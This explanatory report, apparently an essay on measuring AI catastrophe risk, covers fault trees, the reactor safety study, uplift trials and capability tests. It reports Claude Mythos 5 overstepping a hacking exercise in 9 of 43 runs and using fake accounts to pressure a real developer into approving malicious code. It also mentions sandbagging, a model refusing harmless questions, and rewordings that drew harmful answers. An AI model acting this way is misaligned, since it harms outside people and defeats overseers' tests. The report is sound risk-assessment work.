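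These estimates also showed that the chance of a harmful response can depend heavily on wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Another AI reworded the question 25 times without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and one version drew a harmful response 19% of the time. A regulator who tests only one phrasing of a dangerous request therefore learns little about how the model responds to other phrasings.

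Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, both groups came from the same AI and the same list of topics, so the smaller group was representative of the larger one by design. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which only the developer has for most leading models, and it relies on another AI to judge which responses are harmful.

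For ordinary software, an analyst can sometimes prove that most inputs are safe and sample only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that always works correctly when its input is below 50, which is true of 99.43% of inputs. A prover, which is a program that reasons about code, can show that the monitor is safe on these inputs without running it. The remaining 0.57% involves a condition too complex for the prover, so the paper's tool draws random inputs only from that part. Each of these is about 176 times as informative as an input drawn from the whole range. The tool adds the uncertainty from sampling to the share of inputs it has not yet examined, and stops when the total is small enough. On programs whose rare failures are concentrated in a few regions, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

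The tool works only on deterministic programs whose inputs follow a known distribution, and it cannot analyze a large language model. But an AI system also contains ordinary code, such as the check that decides whether a coding agent may delete a file. A regulator could ask for this kind of evidence about the check even if nobody can provide it for the model.

### Building a catastrophe out of its parts

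Extrapolation needs near failures of the same kind as the catastrophe. When there are none, engineers can divide the catastrophe into steps that happen often enough to measure. In a fault tree, the engineer starts from the catastrophe and works backward to its possible causes. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all occur, and adds the probabilities when any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate as long as each probability is small.

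Consider a coding agent that permanently destroys a customer's data. This takes three steps: the agent issues a wrong deletion command, an approval check lets it through, and the backup fails. Suppose each happens once in 100 tasks. If they are independent, the data is lost in one task in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that in one task in 1,000 the agent has an administrator's account, which bypasses the approval check and lets it erase the backup. In those tasks a single wrong command destroys the data. They add 10 losses per million tasks, which raises the total to about 11 per million. An engineer who tested the check and the backup separately could still find a one-in-100 failure rate for each, and would underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven.

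The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first failure by the chance of the second given the first, and then by the chance of the third given both. Those conditional probabilities are hard to measure because the combinations are rare. A tree also leaves out any route to disaster its builders did not think of.

### How the reactor study fared

The best-known test of the method began in 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen studied two American plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). According to the study's public summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

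In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and in March a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, which at the study's estimated rate gave about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown.

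By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The study's rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implies about 0.7 meltdowns over that time, but there had been three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which melted five cores. One accident per 4,800 reactor-years is about four times the study's rate. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from the two plants in the study. The United States has had one meltdown in the roughly 5,000 reactor-years since 1975, and the study's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time. The estimate was probably too low for the world as a whole, but half a century of operation has not produced enough accidents to show by how much.

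The study was more successful at identifying where the danger lay. It found that small leaks and operator mistakes mattered more than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. At Fukushima, the backup generators had a shared cause of failure. One tsunami flooded most of them, and three reactors melted down. A regulator who does not trust the final number from a fault tree can still use the tree to decide which safeguards to inspect, and can later check its individual branches through near-miss programs.

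### Applying the method to AI

Reactor engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, but people who model AI risk usually have to rely on expert estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the nonprofit SaferAI built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. Human experts, and language models playing the role of experts, used AI systems' scores on hacking tests to estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A simulation then combined the estimates. Dividing attacks into steps helps people who disagree about the total find the step where they differ. The link between test scores and real attacks is still a matter of judgment.

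Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm, divide it between an AI system's data, hardware and model, and set a limit for each part. Software then monitors the system in use and keeps updating its estimate of each part. The method adds shares of a total, whereas a fault tree multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an accident. Banerjee and Raju do not assume that the parts are independent, and they acknowledge that the system's behavior alone may not reveal which part is responsible. Their mathematical guarantees depend on stated assumptions. The ratings also mean little until someone outside the model decides how bad each harm is and how much is acceptable, which leaves people to supply the hardest number themselves when the harm has never happened.

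### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a developer submits a careful analysis which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. A regulator needs the probability overall. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

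P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a developer's analysis puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about 101 in a billion, roughly a hundred times the figure in the analysis. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion with a new calculation would reduce the total by only about 1%. The developer could do far more by having somebody else check the argument.

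One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.
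- In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The formula makes little difference to ordinary risks. If an analysis gives a 10% chance of failure, a small chance that the analysis is wrong barely changes the total. The formula matters when the calculated risk is much smaller than the chance of a mistake in the analysis, as in any safety case with a calculated risk of one in a billion.

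### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collision could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, one analysis put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year.

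That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk it calculated. The cosmic-ray argument did have a gap, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), when the collider had been running for five years.

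The two men replaced the argument with one based on when planets form. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, so such disasters must be rare. Their new limit was less than one in a trillion per year. The earlier argument was flawed, but the risk still turned out to be low, which is a reason to keep P(X|not A) well below one.

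Some people feared that the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create a black hole that could consume the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference. Such a number is not useful, because the chance of a mistake in any human reasoning behind it is vastly larger. The written analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings was more persuasive, because it gave three arguments instead of a number. Black holes that small should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

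Even so, Ord and colleagues thought the case incomplete. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure. The collider's years of operation without harm since then do not settle the matter, because that record would have been almost certain even if the risk were one in a million.

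### Objections to the formula

In general, uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But when a calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other estimate will be higher, so allowing for error in the calculation nearly always raises the overall estimate.

Another worry is that the formula could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Their answer is that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the risks cancel out. This helps only with hazards that have no plausible mechanism, and the two sides in disputes over AI risk often disagree about whether there is one.

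The most serious difficulty is that P(X|not A) is usually a guess. In the earlier example, changing it from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 raises the total from about one in ten million to one in a million, so a developer and a critic could accept the same formula and still reach very different estimates.

Errors can also make risks look too large. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. If 100 risks all have a true probability of one in 10,000, and analysts' estimates of each are wrong by random amounts, the risks at the top of a regulator's ranking will be the ones analysts overestimated most. An agency that prioritizes the most alarming estimates therefore needs to adjust them downward, while one that reviews a reassuring estimate of one in a billion needs to adjust it upward.

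Ord and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the guesswork. A second team can repeat the calculation, or one team can try to demonstrate a danger while another defends the estimate. An independent argument helps even more. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the arguments share an assumption, that gain may disappear, as it does when safeguards fail from a common cause. A model of a catastrophe should also predict how often smaller accidents occur, so a regulator can test the model by counting them.

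### What survival shows

The historical record cannot include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the record a misleading guide to how likely such disasters are.

Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening on a planet during some long period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and life would survive on 50 of those as well as on the 500 without one. Only 50 of the 550 planets with surviving life, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Historians on those planets who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the event becomes deadlier, and if nobody could survive the event, historians would never find one in their planet's past.

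Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence. Compare the dangerous planets above with 1,000 safer ones where the chance of an eruption is 10%. Of the safer planets, 900 have no eruption, and life survives on 10 of the other 100. If a historian finds no eruption in the record, the odds are 500 to 900 that the historian's planet is in the dangerous group. A visitor from a planet without volcanoes would calculate the same odds. If the historian finds an eruption, the odds are 50 to 10 in favor of the dangerous group, the same ratio as the 500 to 100 obtained by counting all eruptions. Extinction removes the same proportion of the planets with eruptions from each group, so Thomas concludes that the ordinary method of counting works.

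How informative a clean record is depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. If historians take it as given, they compare only the planets where life survived. A clean record then appears on 91% of those in the dangerous group and 99% of those in the safer one, so it barely distinguishes between the groups. If survival counts as evidence, they compare 500 dangerous planets with clean records to 900 safer ones, which is much more informative.

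*Against Anthropic Shadow* supports the second view by imagining a catastrophe that kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People under a blue sky could clearly use its color as evidence that such events are rare, and the probabilities are the same as in the deadly case. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses the Cold War as an example, starting with even odds between a world where humanity had a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction and one where it had a 90% chance. Humanity's survival lowers the probability of the more dangerous world from 50% to 1.1%. Thomas's reasoning seems stronger because it uses the same rule for deadly and harmless events.

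Past survival could be informative about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, because they have threatened life for billions of years. It is of little help in estimating the risk from AI, because the systems that people fear might cause human extinction have never been tried.

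## Randomized trials of what people can do with AI

Any fault tree for an AI-assisted biological attack would include a step where someone must succeed at laboratory work. Researchers can measure whether AI makes that step easier without waiting for an attack. They randomly split volunteers into two groups, give only one group an AI system, and compare how many people in each succeed at harmless versions of the work. The difference is the uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Because the assignment is random, the groups should start with similar skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

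In early 2025 it was unclear how much AI helped novices in biology. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by Luca Righetti for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. That suggested AI might soon be able to guide an amateur through dangerous work. But laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only through practice, which a written test does not measure.

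### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of the question so far. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week, from June to August 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which together represent the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk.

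The 153 participants took a four-hour course in using AI and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The researchers publicly registered their main outcome in advance, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. After the laboratory work had ended, the team decided that one pass mark was too strict. They lowered it before anyone analyzing the data knew who had used AI, so they could not pick a mark that favored one group. The participants knew which group they were in because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving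 them out did not change any of the conclusions.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

If AI had no effect, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76% of the time, so the trial gave no sign of uplift on its main outcome. Whether that is reassuring depends on the trial's statistical power.

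The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the work was much harder than they expected. The internet group had only five successes, so the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant.

A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, then

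n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test that looks only for improvement, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Putting in 6.6% for p₁ and 20% for p₂ gives

n ≈ 6.2 × (0.062 + 0.160) / 0.134² ≈ 76

So a trial of this size could reliably detect uplift only if AI roughly tripled the success rate, from 6.6% to 20%. The table shows the same calculation for other effects.

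| True success rate with AI | Compared with internet alone | Chance that this trial detects it | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.4 times | 15% | 1,300 |
| 13% | 2 times | 39% | 250 |
| 20% | 3 times | about 80% | 76 |
| 26% | 4 times | 96% | 40 |

If AI had doubled novices' chances of success, a trial like this would have failed to detect the effect about 60% of the time. Hong and colleagues calculate similar figures and call the trial underpowered.

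The confidence interval is more useful to a regulator than the words "no significant difference" because it shows which claims the data count against. At 95% confidence, the trial excludes the claim that these models made novices more than 2.62 times as likely to finish the core tasks. It does not exclude a doubling, a reduction by three quarters, or the ratio of 2.15 that the researchers had planned for (40.4% divided by 18.8%).

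The result is much more informative in percentage points than as a ratio. The largest gain compatible with the data is about 7 points, far below the 22 the researchers had planned for and the 15 that experts and professional-grade forecasters had predicted. The two measures differ because so few people succeeded in either group. A regulator worried about how many amateurs could do this work at all would find the result fairly reassuring, but one who believes that many people might try, and that each success could be a disaster, would still worry about a possible doubling.

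### Smaller signs of uplift

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, which provide more data because more people completed them. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

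Among people who attended nearly every session, that gap was significant (80% against 62.5%). This comparison is weaker evidence than one between the full randomized groups, because the people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random selection. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every step and anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

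Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. They added this analysis after the registered one had too few successes, so it deserves less weight. Still, an 85% probability of some benefit is very different from a finding of no effect.

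The trial left out some difficulties a real attacker would face. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so it could not show whether anyone could complete a whole project alone. But a determined attacker might use the models better than the participants did. They were ordinary students, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the AI to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

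### Larger effects on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped novices far more when they worked only on a computer. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

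Both studies used much the same models, so better models cannot explain the difference in their results. The main reason is probably that an AI can answer a written question by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so a participant who copied the model's answer would have done well. In a laboratory, a person also has to recognize the right equipment, carry out each step by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

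Zhang and colleagues' design was also weaker. Ten participants without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Another 47 with scientific training did the longer programming tasks, usually one each. A fourfold effect would be hard to attribute to these weaknesses alone, but the interval understates the uncertainty about its exact size.

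The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect on written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds exaggerate differences in success rates. If 20% of the internet group had written a workable procedure, that ratio would mean 54% of the AI group had, or 2.7 times the share. The institute also reports that in its internal studies, novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship between model use and cell-growing results. Even where one exists, the people who ask more questions may simply be more motivated.

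The same contrast appears outside biology. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run for UK AISI, in which 157 people attempted three simulated cyberattacks. Most estimates of how much AI helped people complete a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. On the easiest attack it raised their completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for people with technical experience.

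In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, whereas the biology trial used models without their usual filters. A trial with safeguards on estimates the risk from the product as sold, while one with safeguards off comes closer to estimating the risk if someone steals the model or gets past its filters. A regulator has to decide which of these risks to measure before ordering a trial.

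The computer studies and the laboratory trial test different steps, so their results do not contradict each other. A fourfold gain in accuracy is alarming if attackers mostly fail for lack of knowledge, but it matters much less if they fail because they cannot carry out the work.

### How a trial result expires

Many people read the Active Site result as proof that tacit knowledge was the barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, tested that explanation against the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They focused on the task of joining pieces of DNA. A person can do the first step, choosing which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them, entirely on a computer.

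In the AI group, 60 people ordered materials and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could work. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of this group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

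If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task. In fact, 16% completed it with AI and 18% without. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skillful, but it shows that bad advice could have hidden a substantial effect.

The explanation matters because a new model can quickly correct bad advice, but novices acquire tacit knowledge slowly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoided several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions. This is evidence that the advice has improved, but only another trial can show how much more novices would achieve with it. Some of the difficulty may well remain. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall,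 September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI was helping working researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

A verdict based on the Active Site trial should say which models were tested and when. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and six more months passed before the results appeared. By November 2026 there was specific evidence that one cause of the low success rate had weakened. A regulator could reasonably keep citing the trial as evidence about mid-2025 models, but not as grounds for clearing a model released in late 2026.

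A finding of large uplift would probably stay valid longer, because new models seldom give worse advice than old ones, although better safeguards could reduce the danger. The success rate without AI should also remain useful for some time. Righetti considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided.

### METR's trials of software developers

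How AI affects developers' speed bears on a different risk claim, that AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR (2026) has run two trials of experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

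| Developers | Start of trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten from the original group | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates point toward a speedup, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

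Suppose a developer has six tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and four that take 20 hours each without AI but two with it. All ten take 140 hours without AI and 68 with it, a saving of 51%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial finds no saving. Random assignment makes the tasks in the two groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them resemble the tasks the developer left out.

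The real bias was smaller than in this example, since METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers who would otherwise have accepted working without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while waiting for one, so they could not say how long a single task had taken. METR concludes that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become.

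Asking people how much AI helps them does not solve the problem. Some developers reported very large speedups, but METR's first trial had shown that such estimates can be quite unreliable. Opinions also shifted in the biology trial, where people without AI became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping.

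METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but they are less like real work. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would also stop developers from holding back tasks, but it might make those who rely on AI even less willing to join.

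A laboratory trial is less exposed to these problems because its organizers choose the tasks and can block AI on the devices participants use. Novices also have no established way of working that a ban on AI would interrupt. But as people come to rely on AI for everyday questions, those willing to spend eight weeks without it may become less typical of the population.

### Regular trials alongside quick tests

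AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, which is far too little time for a trial. In his essay for METR, Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, proposes that companies run quick benchmark tests, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on every new model. About twice a year, researchers would run a larger trial with several models and use the results to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice.

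Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, while Righetti estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. Earlier hands-on trials had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials and describe shared libraries of tasks as one emerging solution. Reusing tasks would save some of the work and make it easier to compare one year's models with the next.

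Two trials a year would still leave long gaps. The first trial took two months in the laboratory and another six to publish. If later trials took as long, results for a model released just after one trial started would arrive fourteen months later, with six months until the next trial and eight more until its results were published. If researchers gave the regulator the main result within a month of finishing the laboratory work, the wait would still be nine months. Righetti suggests that, when regulators need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models come out.

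In the meantime, the regulator would have to rely on benchmarks, and it would need several trials to learn how well they predict laboratory results. The first comparison was discouraging, because models that outscored experts on benchmarks produced no clear uplift on the trial's main outcome. Trials of whether AI helps experts design something new would be even harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

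Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a company keeps control of a model and a later trial finds a danger, it can strengthen the model's safeguards. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the trial would have to happen before release. He also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the gap between them is too long.

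This condition is sensible but hard to meet, because withdrawing a model does not take back what someone has already learned from it. Righetti accepts this risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely, but the two sides may be disputing how likely misuse is. The proposal therefore works best for harms that build up gradually or that society can contain. If a single user could cause irreversible harm, a regulator would need evidence before release or a reason to trust the safeguards already in place.

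Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, and to think in advance about which results would require their use. The size of the effect that would trigger the safeguards determines how large the trial has to be. His example is a gain of 15 percentage points, which would mean more now that the success rate without AI is known. Another trial the size of Active Site's would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting such a gain. A regulator that wanted to act on a mere doubling of the success rate would need a trial with about 250 people in each group.

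## Tests of the models themselves

A trial with human participants takes months, but a developer or a government laboratory can test a model without them in days. These tests therefore supply much of the evidence a regulator has when a company releases a new model. Capability tests measure what a model can do when somebody is trying hard to make it succeed, while tendency tests measure what it does when nobody has told it to cause harm. The claim about the coding agent concerned a tendency. The agent had permission to change files, so it could delete customer data, and the dispute was over how often it would do so without instruction.

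Tests of capability and tests of tendency call for opposite methods. A capability tester removes safeguards, supplies good tools and allows many attempts. A tendency tester has to reproduce the conditions in which the model operates and interfere as little as possible. If a model steals a password because a tester ordered it to, the tester learns that it can steal passwords, but not whether it would do so without being told to.

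A capability test can still reveal a tendency by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise, set by AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

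Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. That rate applies to a model without safeguards, working on a hacking task with internet access, and the rate in ordinary customer use could be far lower. But the result disproves any claim that the model never does such things.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks of that kind, but a model that fails may still be able to, because the tester may not have fully elicited, or drawn out, its abilities.

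The same model can score differently depending on its settings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, and a model passes a group only if it answers all four correctly on repeated tries. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, passed 8.0% of the groups at its lowest reasoning setting and 44.7% at a high one, so testing it only at the lowest setting would have greatly underestimated it.

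Testing a model too few times can also understate what it can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. A model might also deliberately underperform during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Capability tests can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that none of the public models METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks,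 based partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. Five months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### High averages and unreliable models

The average score on a test can hide how often a model fails at something it is able to do. On a single try, the five best models in Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

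The drop would have been much larger if errors had been random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

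Small changes to a question greatly affected how often models failed it. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions produced only 11 wrong answers in total. In general, a model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so most failures did not come from a missing skill. A tester who used only one version of each question would have missed many of these failures.

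Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

The score a regulator needs depends on the risk claim. If the claim is that a model can help someone build a weapon, one success in many attempts is enough, because the person can keep trying. In the exam, almost every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every group. If the claim is that a model can safely check prescriptions, the regulator needs to know how often all the answers in a group are right. The single-try average doesn't measure how often a model succeeds at least once or how often it succeeds every time.

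These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. That makes the exam harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody measured how consistent the volunteers were. The score also mixes capability with tendency, because it counts a refusal as a failure. Opus 5.5 refused some harmless questions, and without those refusals its consistency score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

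### When the model recognizes the test

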